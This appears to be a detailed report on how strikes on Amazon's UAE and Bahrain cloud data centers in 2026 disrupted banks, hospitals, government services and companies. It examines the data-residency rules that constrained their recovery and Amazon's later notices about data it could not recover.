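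The public record on the permissions ends in May and does not show whether the CBUAE later extended them, let them expire or ordered banks to bring their data back to the UAE. The National returned to the subject in August but only repeated what Al Ghurair had said in the spring. By then the fighting had resumed and Amazon's UAE region was still unreliable, so the CBUAE would have had good reason to extend the permissions.

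*Finance Runs On Digital Infrastructure; Hence It Must Be Sovereign* (Wright, 2026), a commentary on a consultancy's blog, says the CBUAE had already granted the same kind of temporary permission during the Covid pandemic in 2020. It attributes this to unnamed officials and cites no document. Wright is also careless about the strikes themselves, putting the first drone strike at 4:30 in the morning, twelve hours too early, and wrongly saying that both zones failed at once. The claim about 2020 could still be true, but the data centers were intact then, so any permission must have served a different purpose, perhaps to let staff or contractors work on bank systems from abroad. In May, Al Ghurair repeatedly compared the war with the pandemic, but all the comparisons in The National's account were about money.

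Wright also writes that FAB remained severely disrupted after the permissions arrived and that its problems lasted for weeks. According to a release note for FAB's iPhone app, customers who update it can "now access selected FAB Mobile banking services", so at some point the bank had restored only part of the app. This may support Wright's account, but the note is undated and could refer to another outage.

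FAB's *Banking Fee Refunds & Support Measures* offered to refund customers' fees until 31 March on international transfers and on cash withdrawals at any ATM in the country. FAB gave no reason on the page. The refunds may have been meant to make up for a broken app, especially as they covered transfers made at a branch. But they also covered transfers made in the app, which would be odd if nobody could use it, and FAB waived the fee for postponing loan payments, which looks like general wartime help. FAB's recovery probably came in stages and may well have taken longer than ADCB's, but Wright is the only source for the claim that it took "weeks".

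### Branches of foreign banks

Branches of foreign banks that were allowed to run on the parent bank's system abroad, with only a copy in the UAE, should in theory have had fewer outages, but whether they did is unknown. The banks that the press named in March were all Emirati, though Emirati banks also have the most retail customers, so their failures were the most likely to make the news. Citi said that its UAE services had continued without interruption, according to Gulf News' *UAE banking services not interrupted after evacuations, branch closures*, but it was referring to evacuated offices and closed branches rather than the cloud.

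The legal option may also be less widely used than it sounds. Semafor notes that international banks often complain about having to duplicate their data storage across the Gulf, which suggests that many of them keep more than a spare copy there. Even with an account ledger abroad, a bank's app may not work, because customers cannot log in if the server that checks their passwords is in the damaged region.

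A fair comparison would require knowing which branches have the CBUAE's approval, where each ran its app and ledger, and how long each was down, but none of this is public.

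## Bahrain's banks, government agencies and regulators

Banks in Bahrain needed much less permission than banks in the UAE to follow Amazon's advice. Since July 2022 the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) had allowed them to store data with a cloud provider abroad without asking first, as long as they told it soon afterwards. Some of the government's online services failed in late March, but it is not public which ones depended on Amazon or where the government kept its backups.

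The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) is the country's only financial regulator, and its Rulebook binds every firm it licenses, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2026* (2025). A bank therefore can't come under another regulator by setting up in a free zone, as it can in the UAE. At the end of 2025 Bahrain had 83 banks with assets of $254.4 billion, according to the CBB's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). At least 49 of them were branches rather than locally incorporated banks.

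### What the central bank required

Under the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB)'s *Outsourcing Requirements* (2022), a bank needs approval before it outsources anything to an outside company abroad, "excluding cloud data services". For cloud data services, it only has to notify the CBB within five working days of signing the contract, whether the provider is in Bahrain or abroad. The same rule appears in the CBB's *Operational Risk Management* (2004), a part of the Rulebook on conventional banks' disaster planning and record-keeping that the CBB has revised many times since. The CBB also applies the rule to other kinds of licensed firms.

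| What a bank in Bahrain wants to do | What the CBB requires |
|---|---|
| Store a backup with a cloud provider in Frankfurt | Notification within five working days of signing |
| Run its systems in its parent company's data center in London | The same |
| Hire a company in Mumbai to run the bank's own servers | Approval, requested at least 30 days ahead |
| Keep customers' original account-opening documents abroad | Originals should normally stay in Bahrain |
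| Keep board minutes and audit reports abroad | Originals or paper copies must be at its premises in Bahrain |

On Monday 2 March, when a strike damaged Amazon's first Bahrain zone, a Bahraini bank could have signed a contract for storage in Frankfurt and started copying data that night. It would have had until Monday 9 March to tell the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB). A bank whose contract with Amazon already covered other regions may have had nothing new to sign or report, though a careful bank would have told the CBB anyway.

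The outsourcing chapter does not define "cloud data services", but a stored backup surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a complete banking system that a foreign software company runs on rented cloud machines, because the chapter lists data processing and cloud services as separate examples of outsourcing. If the exemption does not cover such a system, the bank must apply for approval at least 30 calendar days before it commits itself. The CBB promises an answer within ten working days of receiving a complete request, whereas the UAE's central bank sets itself no deadline. Even so, a bank that applied on 2 March could not have committed itself before 1 April, the day of the reported missile strike on the site in Hamala that housed Amazon equipment.

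Supervisors' access to data matters more in these rules than where the data is stored. A bank's contract with a provider must give the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) and the bank's auditors unrestricted access to everything the provider holds on the outsourced activity, and must cover confidentiality and encryption. The bank's records must be "accessible at any time from within the Kingdom of Bahrain", unless the CBB agrees otherwise in writing. A bank can meet this requirement with a copy in Frankfurt that staff in Manama can open, but not with a copy in a Bahraini data center that has no power.

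A bank in Bahrain whose local data center had failed could come back into compliance by moving its only full set of records abroad, whereas an Emirati bank would breach Article 6.1 of the UAE regulation by doing so.

Bahrain has residency requirements for some records, but they are narrow and mostly concern documents. Original account-opening, due-diligence and transaction documents "should normally be kept in Bahrain" if the business is booked there. A bank must also keep its internal policies, minutes, correspondence with the CBB, audit reports and training records at its premises in Bahrain, as originals or on paper. These rules don't prevent a bank from sending copies abroad. For customer data on a bank's computers, the rules require notification and guaranteed access, with prior approval for some foreign contracts.

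Christian's description of regulated customers who could not legally move their data therefore fits Bahrain's banks even less well than the UAE's. Semafor also overgeneralizes by describing strict residency rules for customer data as normal across the Gulf.

### A change that came before the war

The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) used to be stricter about outsourcing. Its *Outsourcing of Functions Containing Customer Information* (2016) required prior written approval for outsourcing work that involved customers' information, even to another company in the same group. As amended in October 2017, the rule expressly covered cloud services. That month the CBB also changed another part of its outsourcing rules to allow banks to use the cloud, though they still needed approval when customers' information was involved. A year later it sent banks a circular about an AWS cloud session.

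In April 2022 the Central Bank of Bahrain's *CBB Consultation on Outsourcing Requirements* proposed a single set of outsourcing rules to replace those in every volume of the CBB Rulebook, and gave firms until 11 May to comment. The new chapter, with its exemption for cloud data services, entered the Rulebook that July. That exemption, the most important relaxation for a bank leaving Amazon's Bahrain region, had been in the Rulebook for more than three and a half years when the drones struck.

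Amazon's own guidance did not reflect the current rule. AWS's *Bahrain*, a compliance page for financial firms, tells them to get the CBB's written approval before any new material outsourcing and to apply at least six weeks ahead. It cites a section that the CBB deleted in July 2022. A firm that followed this guidance on 2 March would have expected to wait until mid-April, around the time Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain. A large bank's compliance department should have known the current rule, but a small payments company might well have relied on Amazon's page.

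### Planning for a destroyed data center

The CBB had demanding written rules on disaster recovery. It expected banks to plan for the "complete destruction" of the buildings and surrounding infrastructure housing their offices or service providers, and for extended use of backup facilities. Banks had to set a recovery time and a recovery point for each critical function, and senior management had to approve both. They also had to copy vital records off-site as soon as possible after creating them, and to consider instantaneous copying for certain critical operations.

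The Central Bank of Bahrain required a bank's backup site to be "sufficiently remote" from its main one and not to depend on the same physical infrastructure, such as the power grid, but set no minimum distance. Its example of an improbable but severe threat was a terrorist bomb, which might destroy one building and leave a backup across town intact, whereas an air campaign could hit both. The rules permitted a backup abroad, out of range, but left each bank to decide whether to pay for one.

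The CBB also advised banks not to rely too heavily on outside suppliers for recovery, particularly suppliers that many institutions use, such as Amazon. If hundreds of customers leave one region at the same time, their supplier may not have room for all of them elsewhere. Banks were supposed to make sure that the supplier would have the capacity.

Branches of foreign banks had more options. If the CBB agreed in writing, they could follow their head office's recovery arrangements instead of the Rulebook's. They could also have another company in their group process their data, and needed only to notify the CBB. Many of the 49 branches could therefore have been running on systems far from the Gulf. There are no public figures for how many were, or for how many banks of any kind used Amazon's Bahrain region.

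A second copy within Bahrain was also possible, in a bank's own data center or with a local company. The telecoms company Batelco sells data and business services there (Bahrain This Month, 2026), but its site in Hamala also housed Amazon equipment. A customer that rented space from Batelco as an alternative to Amazon could have ended up with both copies in one compound, and would have had to ask which building each was in. It is unknown how much spare capacity local companies had in March, or whether any of them took in Amazon's customers.

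### Personal data

Banks, government agencies and other organizations also had to consider Bahrain's Personal Data Protection Law (Law No. 30 of 2018), which restricts transfers of personal data abroad. An organization may send data to countries on a list approved by the data-protection authority. For other countries, it needs the authority's permission or an exception, such as the consent of the person concerned.

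This law is also a system of permissions, regulating where a copy of the data may go without requiring the original to stay in Bahrain. A bank that had properly notified the CBB could still break it by choosing the wrong country. The CBB's electronic banking rules require banks to protect customers' data in line with the law, so the CBB's exemption for cloud services does not exempt them from this law. A separate 2018 law covers data that foreign customers store in Bahrain.

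The approved list could greatly help a bank choosing among Amazon's other regions. If the destination was on the list, the bank did not have to collect consent from every customer, the hardest requirement for an Emirati bank to meet quickly.

### Government services

Bahrain's government adopted a cloud-first policy in 2017, under which agencies were to consider cloud services before buying their own equipment. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019. The policy did not require agencies to keep data in Bahrain, but it gave them a reason to depend on providers such as Amazon.

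People in Bahrain deal with the state largely through bahrain.bh, a portal that combines licensing, payments, documents and approvals. The Information and eGovernment Authority (iGA) oversees it, along with the systems that check people's digital identities and pass data between ministries. Because these systems are closely connected, a failure in one can stop services that run elsewhere. For example, a person may be unable to renew a license because the server that confirms their identity is down.

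On 23 October 2025, four months before the war, the iGA (2025) said that a global cloud disruption had affected a few government systems, websites and apps. Later that day it announced that all services were back (*Digital Government Services are now operating normally after resolving the technical issue*, 2025). The iGA did not name the provider, but AWS had had a major outage that began in the United States earlier that week. If that was the cause, some Bahraini government services already depended on computers outside the country. They did not necessarily store data there, since a program running in Bahrain can fail when a login service it relies on abroad goes down.

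The war made the online services more important. To help keep people safe, the iGA (2026) reminded them on 1 March 2026 that they could use the portal and the MyGov app for identity cards, addresses, and birth and death records. Amazon lost its first Bahrain zone the next morning. On 19 March the authority's chief executive, Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, toured an identity-card center in Isa Town to check that its services were continuing, according to the iGA's *Committed to Ensuring Business Continuity in serving the Citizens and Residents* (2026). The center also offered help in person, so people did not have to rely entirely on the internet.

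On 24 March, the day Amazon confirmed the new disruption in Bahrain, AFP's journalists there could not open the government's portal for online procedures or several other services, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

Amazon's disruption is the most likely explanation for the portal's outage, but Batelco, the country's main telecoms company, also apologized for a technical problem at that time. A network fault could have made the portal unreachable even if its servers were running. The two companies' problems could also have had the same cause, since they shared at least one site. The government has not published an account that would settle the cause, and there is no public figure for how long the portal was down.

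It is also unknown whether any ministry permanently lost records. Markovic (2026) reported in September, in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, that AWS could not recover some of its customers' data in Bahrain, but nobody has said whether this included government data. An outage of the portal does not prove such a loss, because an agency with a good backup can still need days to restore its website.

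### The central bank's statement and relief package

On 11 March the Central Bank of Bahrain announced that banks and other financial firms were serving customers efficiently, "with strong safety and redundancy measures in place", and that payment systems were working (*Bahrain’s Banking and Financial Sector Continues to Operate Normally*, 2026). The statement does not mention Amazon, cloud services or where banks kept their data.

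The claim was more plausible than the UAE central bank governor's similar claim six days earlier. Amazon had lost only one zone in Bahrain by then, most of the region still worked, and no Bahraini bank is known to have had an outage like that of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. But "redundancy" could mean a copy in Europe or just a copy in another of Amazon's Bahrain zones. Banks had about three weeks between the first damage and the disruption of 23 March to make a copy abroad, and the CBB's rules let them do so without waiting for an answer. The number of banks that did so is not public.

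In mid-April the CBB announced a six-month emergency program with 7 billion dinars ($18.6 billion) of liquidity support, Abdallah reported for Reuters. Individuals and companies could defer loan and credit-card payments for three months. The CBB cut the share of deposits that banks must hold in reserve from 5% to 3.5% and lowered two minimum liquidity ratios from 100% to 80%. These measures could help banks whose borrowers had lost income in the war, but they did not help banks that could not access their own records.

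The CBB's board discussed the program again at its second meeting of 2026, along with a currency-swap agreement with the UAE's central bank, according to The Daily Tribune's *CBB Reviews 2026 Performance as Money Supply, Deposits and Lending Rise* (2026).

### Whether Bahrain changed its rules

Semafor reported on 10 March that no Gulf country outside the UAE had similarly loosened its data rules. The public record, though incomplete, shows no such change in Bahrain. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Ad-hoc Communications*, a list of its circulars to Islamic banks, shows only one for 2026 up to 17 April, the guidelines on loan deferral and liquidity dated 14 April.

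The same list has no entries for March 2026. For March 2020, when the Covid pandemic reached Bahrain, it has 14, including one on keeping services running. The CBB either saw little need for new instructions in 2026 or gave them another way. On 11 March it said it was "coordinating closely" with banks, which could have meant phone calls and letters to individual firms.

RegAlert, a third-party index of regulatory publications, lists three CBB consultations with dates in 2026, up to 19 July. Two are dated early March but had probably opened before the war, because the index dates the 2022 outsourcing consultation by its deadline. The three concern payment services, initial capital and the law of commerce, and none is about cloud services or hosting data abroad. But a regulator does not need to consult the whole industry before letting one bank move its records in an emergency.

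These lists cover neither the iGA nor the data-protection authority, and they stop before the autumn. No rule change by either body is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that neither acted, because the data-protection authority could have permitted a particular transfer, or the iGA could have told a ministry to move its systems, without publishing anything.

The lack of a public exemption means less in Bahrain than it would in the UAE. An Emirati bank needed approval to send customer data abroad, so word of the March permissions spread through the industry and reached the press. A Bahraini bank could move its data to a cloud provider in another country under the ordinary rules and notify the CBB, and the notification would normally stay private. If the bank needed an exception to the requirement that its records be accessible from Bahrain, for instance while it rebuilt its systems,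 the Rulebook already let the CBB grant one by letter.

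## UAE government bodies and health-care providers

Hospitals and government agencies in the UAE had less freedom to follow Amazon's advice than banks in either the UAE or Bahrain. An Emirati bank could keep a copy of its records abroad with the right permissions, while a hospital needed an exception to a federal law that bans foreign copies. Federal and local rules, some unpublished, required agencies to keep much of their data in the country. No UAE hospital or agency is known to have said publicly that it lost service because of the drone strikes, moved its data or received an exemption.

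### The ban on health data abroad

UAE Legislation's *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019) is the official English text of the country's health-data law. Article 13 forbids anyone to store, process, generate or transfer health data outside the UAE if the data relates to health services provided in the country. The only exceptions are those a health authority allows by resolution, in coordination with the Ministry of Health and Prevention. The law also applies in the free zones.

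Violators face a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000). The law firm Hadef & Partners notes in its disaster-recovery guide, *Crisis management understanding data localisation rules in the UAE*, that the fine applies to "whoever" breaks the rule. A software company could be liable if its system automatically switches to servers in another country and moves a hospital's records there. Hadef & Partners warns that the hospital generally can't agree to cover the company's fine.

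The same law requires health-care providers to keep records available to authorized people and to retain them for at least 25 years after a patient's last procedure. A hospital that loses its only copy in a fire can't meet these duties, but sending a backup abroad without an exception breaks Article 13. The hospital can comply with all of these rules by keeping a second copy elsewhere in the UAE.

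### Whether an exception covers an emergency

The ministry listed the exceptions in Decision 51 of 2021, which took effect on 16 May that year, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Health data transfers outside the UAE*. The ten exceptions include scientific research, simple wearable devices, insurance claims and online health services. Global Compliance News' *United Arab Emirates Health Data Law permitted transfers of health data* (2021) also lists reports on the safety of medicines. Neither that article nor Simmons & Simmons' *UAE Health Data Law update* (2021) describes an exception for backups, disaster recovery or emergencies.

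Most of these exceptions would not help a hospital restore its systems. The one for insurance claims, for example, requires encryption, bars any data that identifies a patient and requires the data to be kept in the UAE as well. More than half of the ten require the patient's approval. A hospital could probably get approval from a patient about to fly to London for treatment, but not from 200,000 former patients in one night.

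The last exception is much broader, covering "any other health information or data which the health authority approves its transfer", which could include a complete backup. An authority could therefore have approved an emergency copy abroad without a change in the law. But Simmons & Simmons noted in 2021 that it was unclear how to apply for this approval, and no emergency procedure or response deadline is publicly known.

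### Stricter rules in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi and Dubai each have their own health authority, and Abu Dhabi's rules are stricter. In June 2022 its Department of Health ordered the facilities it licenses to certify by the end of the year that they complied with its security standard. At the time, the standard barred them from sending health data abroad and required them to disconnect cloud services that handled it, even those hosted in the UAE. Global Compliance News' *Abu Dhabi Department of Health requires licensed entities to comply with strict* (2022) noted that the order did not mention Decision 51, and interpreted this as a sign that the department expected strict compliance with its standard.

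The department issued a second version of the standard in May 2024. According to Hadef & Partners, cloud systems are now acceptable if they are physically in the UAE, but health information and its copies must stay in the country even if they are encrypted or anonymized. A hospital in Abu Dhabi therefore could not cite encryption as a reason to move this data abroad, an argument that was open to banks.

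The Dubai Health Authority allows transfers abroad if an exception under federal law applies and the authority approves. Chambers and Partners' *TMT 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated nine days before the war, draws the same contrast between Dubai and Abu Dhabi. It also mentions exemptions from Abu Dhabi's limits on cloud use but does not specify whether they could cover a copy abroad.

### A hospital on 2 March

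Suppose a private hospital ran its patient-record system in Amazon's UAE region and lost it on Monday 2 March, when the second zone failed. If the hospital had followed Amazon's advice and restored its records in Europe, it would have broken the law unless an exception applied. The options open to the hospital would have depended on where it was licensed.

| Option | Approval needed in Dubai | Approval needed in Abu Dhabi |
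|---|---|---|
| Work on paper until Amazon repairs the region | None | None |
| Restore a copy from the hospital's own server room | None | None |
| Restore a copy with another cloud provider in the UAE | None for a transfer abroad, since the data stays in the country | The same, but possibly the Department of Health's authorization to share data with a third party |
| Restore all records abroad | Dubai Health Authority, in coordination with the ministry | Department of Health, in coordination with the ministry, and against the department's own standard |
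| Send one patient's records abroad at that patient's request | The patient and the Dubai Health Authority | The patient and probably the Department of Health |

The best option was a recent copy in the hospital's own server room, because it needed no approval and did not depend on Amazon. The next best was another cloud provider. Microsoft and Oracle had also invested in data centers in the UAE, according to *Cloud Security in the UAE* (2026), the consultancy Protiviti's collection of interviews with security chiefs. But a new contract with Microsoft would not have helped a hospital whose only copies were in Amazon's region.

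A hospital in Dubai had a plausible legal way to store its data abroad. It could have asked the health authority to approve a temporary copy in Frankfurt under the broad exception, and that approval might have met both the federal and the local requirement. However, the authority would still have had to coordinate with the ministry during the first week of the war.

A hospital in Abu Dhabi would have been asking the Department of Health to make an exception to its own standard. The department could presumably do so, since it wrote the standard and federal law lets a health authority approve transfers, but the hospital could not have relied on an exception in its recovery plan.

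Christian's claim that regulated customers had to wait out the downtime therefore fits hospitals better than banks. But the claim is an inference from the rules, and Christian names no hospital or agency that had to wait. The claim also leaves out the broad exception and the option of restoring a copy elsewhere in the UAE. It is close to true for an Abu Dhabi hospital with no second copy in the country.

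The fine for breaking Article 13 was far below the central bank's maximum, and a large hospital might have paid it rather than treat patients for a week without their records. But a health authority can add disciplinary fines of up to 1 million dirhams and cut a hospital off from the central system for exchanging health records. When Abu Dhabi enforced its standard in 2022, facilities that failed to get a certificate also risked having their licenses suspended.

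### Which government data must stay in the country

No single public regulation specifies which government data must stay in the UAE, but Hadef & Partners write that government bodies across the country expect sensitive data to remain there, and that some of the relevant standards are not public. According to Chambers and Partners, the usual position is that data is stored onshore unless someone authorizes otherwise.

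The UAE's federal Cyber Security Council has a cloud-security policy that binds government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and cloud providers. According to Pinsent Masons' *Security policy supports shift to cloud in the UAE*, customers must know where their data is "at all stages", keep backups, write recovery plans and decide how long an interruption they can tolerate. An agency that had followed the policy should have known by the evening of 1 March which of its systems were in the region hit by fire and where the copies were.

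It is less clear whether the policy itself requires local storage. The official summary, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cloud Security Policy*, describes the section on data location as a way to make customers aware of where their data is. But an executive quoted in The National's *Microsoft brings AI data processing to UAE to boost compliance* (2025) said the council requires the government, banking, telecoms and energy sectors to store and process data within the country. He may have been referring to parts of the policy that the summary leaves out, or to separate instructions. He was also speaking at the launch of a local hosting service, which a strict reading of the policy would help promote.

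A separate federal policy on connected devices, such as smart meters, classifies data more clearly. It requires companies to store secret, sensitive and confidential data "primarily" in the UAE, and sets conditions for sending sensitive private-sector data abroad. The word "primarily" suggests that the policy might allow a copy abroad, but it has a separate residency requirement for government data. Federal agencies may rent servers only from cloud providers registered with the telecoms regulator, and Protiviti lists data residency among the conditions.

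Dubai regulates cloud providers as well as the government agencies that use them. A provider must register with the Dubai Electronic Security Center before serving the emirate's government, and Al Tamimi & Company report that the center restricts providers from storing Dubai government data outside the UAE. The center's security rules also apply to semi-government organizations and some private operators of critical infrastructure, whose data is often classed as "Secret" or "Sensitive". To follow Amazon's advice, a Dubai agency would have needed the center to relax its rules for Amazon too. A public hospital there would presumably have needed the center's agreement as well as the health authority's.

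Abu Dhabi's standards name the emirate's own government infrastructure as the place for data classed as "Restricted", though Al Tamimi & Company note that the standards don't define the term. Agencies that followed the standards would have kept their most sensitive files out of Amazon's data centers, so the strikes may have hit less critical systems such as public websites.

An official who moved classified data abroad without authorization might face prosecution. Hadef & Partners consider this a theoretical risk under the penal code's provisions on damaging state interests, but few civil servants would take it during a war.

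### What agencies and hospitals did

The only direct claim that government services failed comes from *When the Cloud Meets the Ground* (2026), an article by the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory. It says the strikes "temporarily affected government portals", but names no portal and cites no source. The article is unreliable on related points. It dates the loss of both UAE zones to 1 March, and it attributes the two-day closure of the stock markets both to technology failures and to an effort to prevent a crash. Some government websites may well have failed that week, since so many other services did, but the article is weak evidence that they did.

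There is even less public information about hospitals. The closest thing to an official account of a health institution's systems is an interview that Eissa Naser Al Hammadi, security chief of Abu Dhabi's Department of Health, gave Protiviti in late 2025. He said that the department split its computing between the cloud and its own premises, and named geopolitics among the reasons for keeping control of sensitive health data. He would not disclose how much was in the cloud and did not name the providers, so the interview does not show what, if anything, the department lost in March.

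Agencies that needed to leave Amazon had at least one domestic alternative from before the war. In July 2025 the telecoms company du announced a cloud only for government bodies, which keeps all data in the UAE and offers disaster recovery, according to BTW Media's *UAE rolls out HyperCloud to secure government digital assets*. Moving there from Amazon would not have required sending data abroad. No agency has said that it made this move after the strikes, and du's spare capacity in March is not public.

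### The Cyber Security Council's temporary permission

Clyde & Co's *Middle East Operational Resilience* (2026) reports that by early April the council had introduced a temporary workaround that let local organizations store "certain datasets" abroad. If this is right, the UAE relaxed its rules for more than banks. The law firm is the only known source, and it gives no official text, end date or list of the organizations and data covered.

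Clyde & Co may have been describing the central bank's permissions and named the wrong authority, since both measures were temporary and limited to some data. Alternatively, the council could have acted alongside the central bank, since it is responsible for critical infrastructure. The firm's broader wording, "local organisations", slightly favors a separate measure.

Even a separate measure may not have helped hospitals, because Article 13 gives the health authorities the power to approve transfers, in coordination with the ministry. The council's permission alone would probably not have been enough. In their article, Clyde & Co list health and government data among the categories that the law often requires to stay in the country, and advise clients to check quickly whether they may move data even temporarily.

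Regulators may have granted other permissions privately. Hadef & Partners advises companies that host government or other regulated systems to approach regulators such as the Dubai Electronic Security Center about emergency moves, and writes that in its experience these regulators are "prompt to respond with solutions". This suggests that companies could get more help by contacting a regulator directly than the written rules imply. But the firm does not describe any solution, and its examples of regulators do not include a health authority.

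In public, the council talked mostly about cyberattacks. On 16 March it ran exercises to test how ready government entities were, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000*. Aletihad's *UAE maintains advanced cybersecurity ecosystem to address any potential cyber threats* (2026) reports that five days later the council's head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, toured cyber operations centers and said the country was highly prepared for such attacks. Neither event shows whether agencies could recover from losing a building.

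### More backups inside the country

Christian suggested in April that governments might eventually have to amend residency laws to allow foreign backups. As of early December 2026, neither the ministry nor the health authorities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai are known to have made such a change for health data or announced an emergency exemption. They could still have let individual hospitals move data abroad by approving transfers by letter.

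The known measures for government bodies and hospitals have added protection within the UAE rather than moving data abroad. In July the ruler's representative in Al Dhafra, the western part of Abu Dhabi emirate, praised the establishment of backup data centers there for the National Cloud, according to Aletihad's *Hamdan bin Zayed receives UAE Cyber Security Council delegation* (2026). If the buildings were already finished, the planning almost certainly began before the war, because less than five months had passed since the first strike. The backups are some distance from the main systems, but Iranian missiles can reach Al Dhafra too.

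In October the council, the computer maker Dell and the cybersecurity company CPX announced a "National Vault" to protect critical operational data in government services, health care, energy and transport. Al Kuwaiti said the vault would strengthen recovery and keep essential services running, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطور «الخزنة الوطنية» لتعزيز حماية البيانات* (2026). The partners presented it mainly as a defense against cyber disruption and did not mention the drone strikes. They gave no opening date or location, so it is not yet known whether hospital records would be safer from a missile strike in the vault than in the hospital's own server room. State backups abroad under the UAE's own law are a separate project.

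## Customers with copies abroad and customers who lost data

Technology and media companies wrote more openly about the outage than banks, hospitals and government agencies. Several were working again by 3 or 4 March, at least one from a copy in another country. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one particular UAE zone or only in its Bahrain region.

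### Companies that were back within days

EnterpriseAM, a business news site, ran on AWS in the UAE. Around 3 March, its article *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* reported that the site had been down for more than a day and that the company had resorted to a backup in another jurisdiction. The site was back the next morning, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. The company had moved to "a new AWS jurisdiction" and restored missing data by hand from its own local systems, so its backup abroad was evidently incomplete or out of date. It did not name the country or say how much data was missing.

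EnterpriseAM also listed Careem, a ride-hailing app, and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay among the companies that were running again after outages or poor performance. It reported that affected services were recovering as they moved to AWS data centers in Europe, the United States and Asia, but did not specify which companies moved where.

| Company | Data-residency rule | Where it moved | Working again |
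|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseAM | None known | AWS in another, unnamed country | About 4 March |
| Careem | None known for rides, but the CBUAE's rules cover payment services it licenses | Not public | 3 March |
| Alaan | Depends on who licenses the service | Not public | By about 4 March |
| Hubpay | Depends on who licenses the service | Not public | By about 4 March |

Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reported that Careem said its services were fully operational by Tuesday. That was about two days after the first strike and one day after the second zone failed.

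Moving abroad was mostly a technical problem for a news site. The UAE's general data-protection law sets conditions for sending subscribers' details to another country but does not require a publisher to keep its articles in the UAE. A payment firm also had to check the rules of whichever regulator had licensed it. Neither Alaan nor Hubpay is known to have said whether it asked a regulator for permission, or whether any customer records left the country.

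They may not have needed to move any. Alaan, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, told customers that they could not open its app or web dashboard, or submit receipts, even by WhatsApp or email. Card payments and incoming funds worked as usual, so at least part of the payment system must have run on machines that the outage did not affect.

### Copies that were too close or incomplete

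The software company XEBO had both its main system and its standby system in the UAE. It switched customers to the standby after the first failure, but the wider outage then hit the standby too. XEBO's *Official Service Update* attributes this to trouble in "additional UAE regions", presumably meaning zones, since AWS has only one region there. XEBO offered customers with urgent needs a temporary system in India or Saudi Arabia, with some features missing. It also told customers that no data had been lost, but it wrote this during the outage, months before Amazon finished assessing the damage.

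Kong, which sells software for managing connections between programs, tried to move its Middle East service to other zones in Bahrain on 2 March. Only one zone there had failed, so the move should have worked, but "critical AWS services" in the region did not respond, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By that evening Kong had a read-only version running, but customers still could not change their settings.

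On 6 March, more than four days after first reporting trouble, Sumsub, which checks people's identities for other companies, started running part of its UAE service in the European Union. Sumsub's *AWS UAE Region Infrastructure Degradation* (2026) warned that some records might be missing because the company had not managed to retrieve everything from AWS before the outage. Sumsub planned to return to the UAE once Amazon fixed the region. It did not mention whether it or its clients needed permission to handle UAE users' checks in Europe.

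Customers who had already set up a copy elsewhere could act much sooner. The data company Snowflake's service in the UAE began to fail on 1 March, and less than two hours later, at 14:07 UTC, the company advised customers who used replication to switch to their copies. Customers without a copy might be unable to sign in or query their data, according to Snowflake's *AWS* (2026). Amazon first suggested considering other regions about six hours after Snowflake's advice.

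Customers in Bahrain had more time to get their data out, and some used nearly all of it. SadaPay, a Pakistani payment app that ran on AWS in Bahrain, had been disrupted since the first strikes. Later in March, conditions there worsened overnight and the whole app went down, although debit cards and cash machines kept working, according to Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain*. SadaPay announced on 27 March that the app was fully working again after an outage of several days (HUM News' *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage* (2026)).

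SadaPay recovered just in time, because by 1 April MongoDB customers could no longer move databases out of the Bahrain region. Some customers could still move databases out of the UAE, and as late as June MongoDB was urging customers there to "act now".

### An insurance seller that needed permission

Policybazaar UAE, an online insurance marketplace with an Indian parent company, is the clearest case of a data-residency rule hindering a regulated firm's recovery plans. It kept everything on AWS, and its chief executive, Neeraj Gupta, said in Business Recorder's *India’s Policybazaar UAE unit expects full recovery within 48 hours* (2026) that "our entire operation went bust" for a couple of days.

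By 6 March Gupta estimated that Policybazaar was operating at 60-70% of normal, and expected the rest to return within another 24 to 48 hours. The company was working with AWS to move its data out of the region temporarily. It needed approval from the CBUAE, which requires firms to host insurance data in the UAE. Five days after the first strike, Policybazaar was still discussing the move with the CBUAE, though Gupta expected approval soon. It is not publicly known whether the CBUAE gave it.

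The company therefore recovered most of its operations before it had permission to move the data. It may have used the part of Amazon's UAE region that still worked, or restarted services that did not need the protected records. The rule at least delayed one route to full recovery, but Gupta did not mention losing any data.

A delay could still be expensive. Policybazaar's UAE business brought in premiums of about 5 billion rupees ($54.5 million) in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly $600,000 a day. Some buyers will have come back later, especially for car and health insurance, which are compulsory in the UAE. Others may have bought from a competitor whose website was working.

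### What Amazon said it could not recover

Amazon posted separate notices for the two countries on 15 September. In the UAE it could not restore "resources and data hosted exclusively in the mec1-az2 Availability Zone", according to the notice text in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. That zone caught fire on 1 March. Amazon was still trying to recover data in the other two zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, along with "regional resources" (services that spread their data over several zones).

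The word "exclusively" limits the loss considerably. A virtual disk attached to a rented server normally exists in one zone, so a disk in mec1-az2 with no copy anywhere else is gone. If the owner had also saved a copy to S3, Amazon's regional storage service, that copy was not on the list of losses. It might still be lost, though, because Amazon did not assure customers that it would recover everything it was still working on.

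The Bahrain notice covered the whole region. Amazon could not restore anything held only there, even if a customer had used several of the region's zones. The damage had affected several zones, and CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes Amazon as saying that it "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers in Bahrain therefore suffered a wider loss than those in the UAE, even though the first strike in Bahrain was a near miss.

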